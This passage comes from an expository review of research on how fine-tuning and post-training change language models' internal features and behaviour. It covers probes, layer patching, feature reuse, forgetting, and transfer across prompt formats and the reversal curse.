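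Laubrock can't share any of the three sets of texts, so other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests on the same material. The students who wrote the chat messages haven't yet been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright.

### Statements with "not"

The second task uses public data. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. There were 748 pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest possible d′ is 4.54. Probes reached this maximum in every base model and at least 4.31 in every post-trained one. The models' answers had these values of d′:

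| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training thus fixed the answers of four models. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models, whose base versions assigned only about a quarter of their probability to the words "True" and "False".

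The base models may have encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe fitted on statements without negation scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, a new probe of the same kind scored the true ones higher on average, with d′ of 0.69 and 3.05. This suggests fine-tuning changed how the models represented truth at the answer position, as well as how they used it.

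On plain statements about varied facts, the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, and post-training changed the answers little. The results were less clear on a third task, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Probes did well (d′ between 2.5 and 3.0), but the models' answers stayed poor, and post-training helped some models and hurt others.

### Where the change happened

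To locate the change, Laubrock combined layers from the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of each of two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning had lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 0.59. With the reverse combination, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's first 6 layers were enough to produce the full decline. The weights responsible for the decline were therefore mostly in the early layers.

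Both Apertus hybrids fall outside their parents' range, so some of the effect may come from combining layers that hadn't trained together. The same hybrids stayed close to their parents when judging plain facts, but the models were good at that task, and small disturbances matter more when a judgement is close to chance.

Patching the Apertus models after layer 16 showed that their difference in d′ came mainly from activations over the question and answer cue, which followed the text. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations over the text left its d′ at 0.43, while giving it those over the question and answer cue lowered d′ to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations over the question and answer cue raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In lower layers of Apertus, activations over the text carried part of the difference (22%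 to 46% when the base model received them), so fine-tuning had also changed how the model processed the text.

Frozen probes gave similar results across all six models. When Laubrock moved the probes between base and post-trained versions, their d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average over the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the layers.

For negated statements, Laubrock measured how much of the repair the base model gained from the fine-tuned model's activations:

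| Model (layers) | Largest share from the statement | Nearly all from the positions after it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 82%, layer 12 | 97%, layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48) | 45%, layer 12 | 100%, layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32) | 23%, layer 14 | 96%, layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 19%, layer 11 | 97%, layer 20 |

By about the middle of each network, the difference was in the positions after the statement. In OLMo 2, most of it had first appeared in the positions of the statement itself. This was still true when the statement came before the question, so the difference there couldn't have depended on the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents negation, and the base model's unchanged upper layers could use the new representation.

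The patching results come from only two models for authorship and four for negation, all small by current standards.

### Two thousand labelled examples

The published fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contain 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether a text was by a human or an AI. This might explain why post-training improved one judgement and harmed the other. To test whether examples can have this effect, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also received 1,994 judgements of German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The answers then had these values of d′:

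| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on the correct labels greatly improved the models' judgements of news and textbooks but made their judgements of chat messages worse than chance. The models still represented who wrote the chat messages, since new probes reached a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before fine-tuning. The models had apparently learned to rely on features that are signs of AI writing in news but indicate the opposite in chats.

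Laubrock tested this by fitting a probe on news in the base model and applying it to the chat messages. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models that saw correct labels, and at 0.04 with the answers of models that saw random labels. Classifiers based on words or characters in the news predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). The fine-tuned models therefore seem to have used a feature available before fine-tuning.

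This shows that a small set of examples can determine how a model uses a feature, and in which direction. It doesn't explain the harm from OLMo 2's official post-training, because training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that harm. Those conversations made up only about 2% of the official data, and LoRA may also have limited the effect.

### Which features will fine-tuning pick up?

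If several encoded features fit the training labels, it would be useful to know in advance which one the model will rely on. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that this depends on how easily a probe can extract each feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence the training data give against the wrong one.

In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, a target feature always predicts the label, while a spurious feature only tends to occur with it. In one task, the target is whether a sentence's subject agrees with its verb, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. Training examples that have the spurious feature without the target are evidence against relying on the spurious feature. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily each feature can be extracted using Voita and Titov's description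 length, which is shorter for features that a probe learns easily. They divided the spurious feature's description length by the target's, so a high ratio means that the target is easy to extract relative to the spurious feature.

When the ratio was 1.26, a small network trained on sequences of numbers learned the target with almost no evidence against the spurious feature. When it was 0.001, the network failed even with strong evidence. Across 20 pairs of features in grammar tasks, the rank correlation between the ratio and the fine-tuned model's performance was 0.79 in BERT, 0.83 in RoBERTa, 0.73 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in T5. It was 0.14 in a network with only pretrained word vectors. Lovering and colleagues didn't alter how easy a feature was to extract in the pretrained models, so they couldn't show that ease of extraction caused the preference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language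 Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

Experiments from 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B covered 37 features of text, such as language, formality and whether the text contains lies. In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code. It classified the test examples by language, regardless of whether they were code. Repeating this for 663 pairs of features gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will favor and by how much. For pairs left out of the calculation, these predictions identified the favored feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes trained on the same examples.

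But the two sets of strengths agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across features and a correlation of 0.52 between the winning margins. For probes, the feature that moves the activations further usually wins. Suppose an activation moves by (3, 0) for Spanish and (−3, 0) for English, and by (0, 1) for code and (0, −1) for prose. Spanish code is then at (3, 1) and English prose at (−3, −1), so a simple probe trained to separate them has weights proportional to (3, 1). It gives Spanish prose, at (3, −1), a score of 9 − 1 = 8 and so classes it with Spanish code. Fine-tuning gave much more weight than probes did to small details, such as a random string that appeared once in the passage.

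These results don't directly contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured separately how easily each feature could be extracted. In the newer experiments, the features compete within one probe, and the basic training data contain no evidence against either feature. The position of the activations also matters. The probes used an average over the whole passage, but the size of a feature's effect on the activation just before the answer predicted its fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

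Telling the model which feature to use also usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature, but hardly affected a probe on the passage. An automated research system ran most of these experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

As Lovering and colleagues would predict, evidence against the stronger feature helped. When the training data included a third combination, such as English code with the same label as Spanish code, nearly every classifier moved towards the intended feature. In 69% of cases, the shift was enough to classify the fourth combination correctly. Adding the third combination consistently failed when the stronger feature had too large an advantage, which happened mostly when the intended feature was a behaviour such as lying.

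## Does fine-tuning build new features or reuse old ones?

Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on Laubrock's labelled news articles made it rely on a feature that a probe could already find in the base model. On one view, nearly all fine-tuning works this way: pretraining builds the features, and fine-tuning selects some of them and changes how much the model relies on them. On the other view, fine-tuning can also distort features, erase them or add new ones.

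A model can improve by reusing its old features or by reshaping them, so better test scores don't show which happened. Reuse would be more likely if undoing a small change restored the old behaviour, if the same parts of the network did the same job before and after fine-tuning, or if the base model's gradients predicted what fine-tuning would learn. Reshaping would be more likely if a refitted probe could no longer detect a property that the base model encoded, if it detected one that the base model didn't encode, or if relearning an old skill took as long as learning it from scratch. A rotation of the activations is weak evidence either way, because refitting the probe may be enough to undo its effect.

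### A thin layer over an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers whose skills they could control. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and the letter was nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

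After this training, the model did badly at counting "a". But if the learning rate had been low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons whose removal most helped with counting "a". They call such a small, removable change a wrapper. Linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from most of the fine-tuned models. The probes did worse only when the learning rate was higher and "b" had been very rare in pretraining.

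Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count "a" again. Models that had often counted "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely counted it took about 3,000. A comparison model that first learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a". The models that had rarely counted "b" therefore needed about a third fewer steps than the comparison model, which is much weaker evidence that the old skill survived than the reduction of over three quarters in the other models.

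They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. The best of three methods for fine-tuning against plot twists cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the model that had never seen them. These figures may rest on only 16 stories each, since nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth.

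### Old parts in a better model

Fine-tuning may also improve a model by making an existing computation more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-7B on prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with "Box F contains the". The model gave the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%.

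A transformer's attention components consist of many heads, each of which moves information between positions separately. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that could do the task alone in Llama-7B: accuracy stayed at 66% when they replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
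|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero, so the old heads clearly still produce most of the models' accuracy. But they account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-trained models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including almost all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, such as passing on the position of the right object in the list or copying the object itself, so fine-tuning had apparently extended the same method to more of the network.

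They also patched the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that copy the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, but these heads affect the output directly, so they may largely have passed on the finished answer. Patching the heads that carry the object's position also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because it means the base model's later heads could use the fine-tuned model's position signal without adjustment.

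An old feature can also acquire a new effect. Reasoning models often break off partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this backtracking in a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both the base model and the reasoning model on the reasoning model's solutions, and averaged each model's layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the model's average activation over the solutions in general to get a steering vector for each model.

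The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model a new response to a direction that the base model already had.

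The direction explains only part of the behaviour. It was active in much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model.

### Can the base model's gradients predict the result?

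If fine-tuning is lazy, the base model's gradients should be enough to predict the fine-tuned model. To test this, we can replace the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation:

f(x; θ_ft) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + ∇f(x; θ_base) · (θ_ft − θ_base).

Here θ lists all the weights. The approximation uses the fine-tuned weights but assumes that changing a weight affects the output as it did in the base model.

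Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They presented each task as filling in a blank, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" for a film review. A classifier based on the base model's tangent kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks. In 8 of these, fine-tuning itself also appeared to be lazy, in that the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement and the kernel's entries changed by less than twice their size on average. Both thresholds are generous; the second, for example, would let a typical entry nearly triple.

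The wording of the task mattered a lot. With 64 examples per class, the kernel classifier scored 89.2% on film reviews and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, the kernel classifier scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%. Malladi and colleagues argue that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model needs to change less. They also prove that where full fine-tuning is lazy, LoRA with a large enough rank learns in nearly the same way.

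Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, propose that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers also mostly runs in the lazy regime. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities, to compare published models with their linear approximations. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also rotated the activations less than supervised fine-tuning did.

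This is still a hypothesis. The models were trained on different data and, except for one pair, started from different base models. A small divergence could also mean that reinforcement learning hardly changed the model, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. To rule this out, we would need to compare that divergence with the divergence between each trained model and its base model.

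### How fine-tuning distorts features

Developers often turn a pretrained network into a classifier by adding an untrained output layer and then training everything together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can damage good features. It analyzes a linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the new output layer. Gradient steps change B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The features for any direction at right angles to all of these stay unchanged, but the updated v is applied to every input.

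Suppose that inputs have the form (x₁, x₂), that pretraining has learned the feature x₁ + x₂, and that the correct answer is twice this feature. The only fine-tuning example is (1, 0) with target 2, and v starts at 0. Training with very small steps then gives:

| What we train | Final feature | Final v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
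| Everything together | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

The correct answer is 2 for both inputs. When we train everything together, the feature becomes more sensitive to x₁, so v stops growing at 1.25. That is too small for x₂, whose part of the feature hasn't changed. If we fit the output layer first, v reaches 2 and the error is zero before we start training B, so training everything afterwards leaves the feature unchanged.

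Kumar and colleagues compared ways to adapt pretrained image models, using ten shifts between training and test data. Training only the output layer gave an average accuracy of 83% on familiar data and 66% on shifted data. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains every layer, gave 85% and 59%. Training the output layer first and then every layer beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Ordinary fine-tuning could still do better than training only the output layer if the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor.

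Language models usually keep their pretrained output matrix, so they avoid the worst of this problem. But their answers to the fine-tuning examples still start out partly wrong, and correcting them may change the features for those examples more than for other inputs.

### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in features

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much the features change. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights on assistant conversations. They compared models at the same training loss, so that those trained at higher rates hadn't simply learned more. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, as measured on six other tasks, and the main directions of their activations had rotated further from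 those of the base model.

Their explanation is that doubling a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the fall in the loss. Suppose a small step produces one unit of rotation and lowers the loss by 1, while a step twice as large lowers it by 1.5. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, which produce three units of rotation, or two large ones, which produce four.

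In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured when behaviour and features change during fine-tuning. They pretrained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on data that used only some of these (for example, three of six). The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, but they continued to represent all the expansions as equivalent for orders of magnitude more steps. During this time they could still make good predictions from text that contained the missing expansions, so they were still using the old representations.

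The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute this difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. After t steps, steps in a consistent direction add up to a distance proportional to ηt, while random steps partly cancel and add up to a distance proportional to η√t. When they changed the loss to exclude outputs that were already suppressed, the representations decayed just as before, which suggests that random movement caused the decay. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

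This could also contribute to the effect Rofin and colleagues observed. If two runs have made the same progress, ηt is the same for both, so the random movement η√t is proportional to √η. A learning rate ten times as high would then cause about three times as much random movement.

However, Rofin and colleagues saw much of the rotation in the first steps of fine-tuning, a stage at which the grammar models' representations were still intact. The different measures may explain this, since activations can rotate while equivalent expressions stay close together. The training data also differed, in that the conversations required a new way of responding while the grammar models learned no new rules in fine-tuning.

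Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a small transformer that they pretrained on English and French and fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. It could relearn French almost immediately until then, but much more slowly afterwards. In two larger models that write code, this gap between the change in output and the change in representations appeared only in some cases.

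### How much did the training data teach?

A model that learns a task from a few examples probably had most of the ability already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. They use the same coding scheme as Voita and Titov, but with the model itself as the learner instead of a probe:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test.

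The term ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th correct answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. L_test is the average number of bits per answer for new examples after training, and n is the number of training examples. The excess description length (EDL) is therefore the number of extra bits needed to encode the training answers while the model was still learning.

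Two models can both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 0.2 after 1,000 examples, yet have very different EDLs. If the first model's loss falls steadily over the first 10 examples and then stays at 0.2, its average excess over those 10 is 1.4 bits, so its EDL is 14 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, its EDL is 1,400 bits. The first pattern suggests that training elicited an existing ability, and the second suggests that it taught a new one.

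If the answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new examples. But learning the format of an answer counts towards EDL and can look like learning the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. They expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability, and to rise at first when it teaches one. In experiments that they preview, teaching a model a related skill beforehand made the EDL per example fall steadily instead of rising at first.

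EDL depends on the training procedure and doesn't measure representations. A model could need many examples to learn how to combine old features, or only a few to form a simple new one. A low EDL is therefore evidence that the ability was easy for the base model to learn, but it doesn't identify the features involved.

### When reuse gives way

Reuse is most likely when the new task is close to something the model learned in pretraining. In their counting experiments, Jain and colleagues varied the share of pretraining examples in which the model had to count "b", from 0.1% to 30%. At 30%, fine-tuning mostly strengthened the model's existing ability to count "b", even when many of the fine-tuning examples allowed the shortcut. At 0.1%, the model still tended to reuse an existing ability, but it was the ability to count "a", which failed when the shortcut no longer worked.

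Harder tasks and longer training make larger changes more likely. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on math problems that it rarely solved. As they extended training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems that the base model had never solved in 128 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve some easier ones. The linear approximation also became less accurate, so the model was apparently leaving the lazy regime.

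A low learning rate and a short run help preserve the old features, but how low the rate must be depends on the base model. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining with the same learning rate, and the later ones generally forgot more. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting and the rotation of the activations both jumped after the developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate. At the same point, the model's predictions became more sensitive to small random changes in its weights. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lower pretraining rate made the model more fragile. A fine-tuning rate that was safe for an early checkpoint could therefore damage the features of the finished model.

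## Which kinds of learning carry over to a new input format?

A fine-tuned model can keep all its useful features and still fail when a question takes an unfamiliar form. Whether it fails depends on what changes between training and testing, which may be the wording of the prompt, the form of the answer, the notation or the direction of a relation:

| Change | Trained format | New format | Model | Accuracy, trained format | Accuracy, new format |
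|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Review: … Sentiment:" | "Question: … Answer:" | Three GPT-2 models | High | Still high |
| Form of answer | Multiple choice | Open question | GLM4-9B | 47.7% → 53.2% | 26.6% → 26.6% |
| Notation | Logical formula | Story | Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9% → 70.8% | 4.4% → 0.6% |
| Direction | Name, then description | Description, then name | GPT-3 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Direction | Description, then name | Name, then description | GPT-3 | 96.7% | 0.1% |

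Arrows show accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The GPT-3 rows have no earlier figure because the facts are invented.

A model may score low in a new format because it can't retrieve or apply what it learned, or because it does so but fails to produce the kind of answer the test requires. For example, a model that has only completed sentences about Anya Briar Forger might retrieve her birthplace when it processes a multiple-choice question, yet not reply with a letter. Many experiments change both the input format and the required answer format, which makes these two failures hard to separate.

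### Rewording the prompt

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) fine-tuned three small models from the GPT-2 family to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training prompts gave the review and then the word "Sentiment:". The models stayed accurate when the prompt instead asked a question about the review, or ended in "Label:". Raja and Vats also tested the models without fine-tuning, putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. These models did much worse with the "Label:" prompt, where the labels were "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative".

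Raja and Vats conclude that fine-tuning taught the task itself and not just its wording. But the models that relied on examples had to write the new labels, while the fine-tuned models were classifiers that chose between the same two outputs every time. The review also stayed the same, so a classifier could succeed if the few changed words had little effect on its output. The result shows that a classifier can still work when the wording around the same text changes, which is a fairly easy form of transfer.

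*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) provides a somewhat harder test. It fine-tuned 12 models to draw random samples from a probability distribution specified in the prompt, using a single prompt template. The test prompts presented the same distribution differently, for example with the parameters in JSON (a data format) or with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every fine-tuned model had a lower error on its worst version of the prompt than its base model had on its best. In four of the larger models, the error varied by at most 0.06 across the versions. The smallest models were more sensitive. One version of Qwen3-1.7B had an error of 1.10 with JSON and 0.53 to 0.73 with the other prompts.

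In both studies, the prompt contains all the information the model needs. Rewording may hurt performance more when the model has to recall a fact from its weights, as it did when Jang and colleagues asked for newly learned capitals in a list entry.

### Changing the form of the answer

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model can answer the same question in different formats. They started with 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and used language models to rewrite each one as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank, and an open question. Each question had three wordings in every format, and a model was counted as solving it in that format if it got at least two of them right.

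Before fine-tuning, GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format, but only 12.1% in all four. This gap exaggerates the model's inconsistency across formats, because a model can solve a true-or-false or multiple-choice item by luck. With four options per question, random guessing on these two formats alone would solve about 58% of items in at least one format. Fill-in-the-blank results are more informative because guessing rarely works there. The model solved 24.8% of all items in that format, but failed about half of those in at least one other format.

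Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a separate set of questions. Training on all four formats raised the share of test items solved in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%, while extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left it at 12.1%. Presenting only 30% of the training questions in all four formats gave most of the benefit. The share rose to 17.0% when the researchers selected those questions at random and to 17.8% when they chose the ones on which the base model was least consistent.

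After training on all four formats, the model's accuracy on open questions rose from 26.6% to 34.2%. The test questions weren't in the training data, so the model can't have improved by memorising their answers. This suggests that the base model had some knowledge it couldn't express in an open answer, and that practice with other questions helped it express that knowledge. The improvement on another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, was much smaller, from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions.

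Model size also matters. GLM4-32B, a larger version of the same model, solved 26.0% of the items in all four formats without this training, more than the smaller model solved with it. Training on all four formats raised the larger model's score to 31.1%.

Fine-tuning on documents can also help models answer questions about them. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained Llama models on invented documents and found that the models became more accurate on multiple-choice questions about those documents. The models also gave higher probabilities to the correct answers when the questions had no options, though this doesn't guarantee that they would write those answers. Training on ordinary web text produced neither improvement. However, the larger models beat random guessing on the multiple-choice questions before they had seen any of the documents, so some of the correct options must have been easy to guess.

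### Changing the notation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, tested whether training on logic problems in one notation helps with the same problems in another. A typical problem has several conditions, such as

x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃,

which means that x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true. The model must choose a value for every variable so that all the conditions hold. In a machine-readable format called DIMACS, the same condition is "1 -2 3 0", where the final zero marks the end of the line. In the story format, a girl called Alice will be happy if she gets a crunchy chocolate cookie, a chewy vanilla one or a crunchy peanut one.

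The model must answer with a string of zeros and ones in every format, so a new kind of answer can't explain a failure to transfer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on formulas using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. It became much better at formulas, including larger problems than those in training, but hardly improved on DIMACS or stories. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on formulas rose more than fivefold while accuracy on stories fell almost to zero.

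Part of the problem is that stories are hard for these models. Even after training on stories alone, the larger model solved only 11.3% of them. When trained on both formats, it solved 10.5% of stories and 64.4% of formulas, so it could learn both with only a modest loss on formulas. The DIMACS results are more informative because that format adds no narrative and looks quite similar to a formula. After training on formulas, the smaller model tended to respond to DIMACS problems with long but faulty reasoning.

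DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested without further training, made an error of this kind. It misread the line "-5 -1", which requires variable 5 or variable 1 to be false, as requiring both to be false. An error like this occurs when the model interprets the problem, before it writes an answer.

Changing the task may hinder transfer less than changing the notation. In a related task, the conditions can't all hold, and the model must satisfy as many as possible. Training the larger model on this task, still written in formulas, raised its accuracy on the original task from 12.9% to 41.5%. Transfer in the other direction was slight, from 12.9% to 17.1%. All the stories followed the same template, so other stories might give different results.

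In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an even sharper drop after small changes to the prompt. They fine-tuned two models to transform strings of letters step by step, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Both models were perfect on prompts like those in training. When the researchers altered 5% of the prompt by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, LLaMA3-8B's responses exactly matched the expected ones only 32.3% of the time, and Qwen3-14B's only 10.0%.

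What the researchers call a change of format can also change the question. If the noise deletes a P from the string APPLE, the model has a different string to transform. In smaller models the researchers trained from scratch, altering the letters or the names of the transformations harmed performance far more than altering the other words. Much of the drop may therefore come from missing or corrupted information, so this experiment is weaker evidence about format than *SATQuest*.

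### Reversing a relation

The best-known failure of transfer is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The model answered new questions well when they followed the trained order, but almost never answered correctly when they reversed it.

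Berglund and colleagues found that when the prompt gave a description that had always followed the name in training, the model assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random name from the training data. They tried other model sizes, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders, but none of these helped. They also found the same asymmetry when they trained models on instructions for answering questions. The models were over 80% accurate when the instructions put the question before the answer, and under 7% when they put the answer first.

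"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a well-known celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The models can readily infer "B is A" if the prompt itself contains "A is B". Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared this ability with what Gemini 1.5 Flash learns from fine-tuning. They either fine-tuned the model on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data or put the entire training set in the prompt, then gave it a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. The model was nearly always right with the facts in the prompt but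 almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. The correct names had appeared only at the beginning, so the model rejected them whatever the description was. This explains why it scored below chance, whereas missing knowledge alone would have left it near chance. The test therefore measured the model's habit of producing certain names as well as the link between names and descriptions.

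Fine-tuning did better on a more connected set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took real relations between 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. The fine-tuned model reversed relations more often than chance, though still less often than when the facts were in the prompt. Other facts in the set may have made the reversal unnecessary. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may associate eagles with birds without reversing the first statement.

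The researchers also closed most of the gap by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and fine-tuning on these as well. On the celebrities, this worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had earlier improved reversal by training on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. Like training on several question formats, both methods work by giving the model practice in the form it will later need.

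### Choosing a name and producing one

Multiple-choice questions show that a model can fail to produce a name that it can still recognise. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of celebrity facts and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions in both directions. LLaMA3-8B's scores were typical:

| Order in training | Open: give description | Open: give name | Choose description | Choose name |
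|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 94.4% | 2.7% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 4.9% | 86.1% | 28.1% | 31.4% |

(The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words the model produced. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.)

In the first row, the model almost never produced the right name from a description, but it chose the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. Someone who saw only the open questions would have concluded that the model hadn't connected the name with the description. In the second row, the model could produce the name but did little better than chance at choosing it, so multiple-choice questions aren't just an easier test of the same knowledge.

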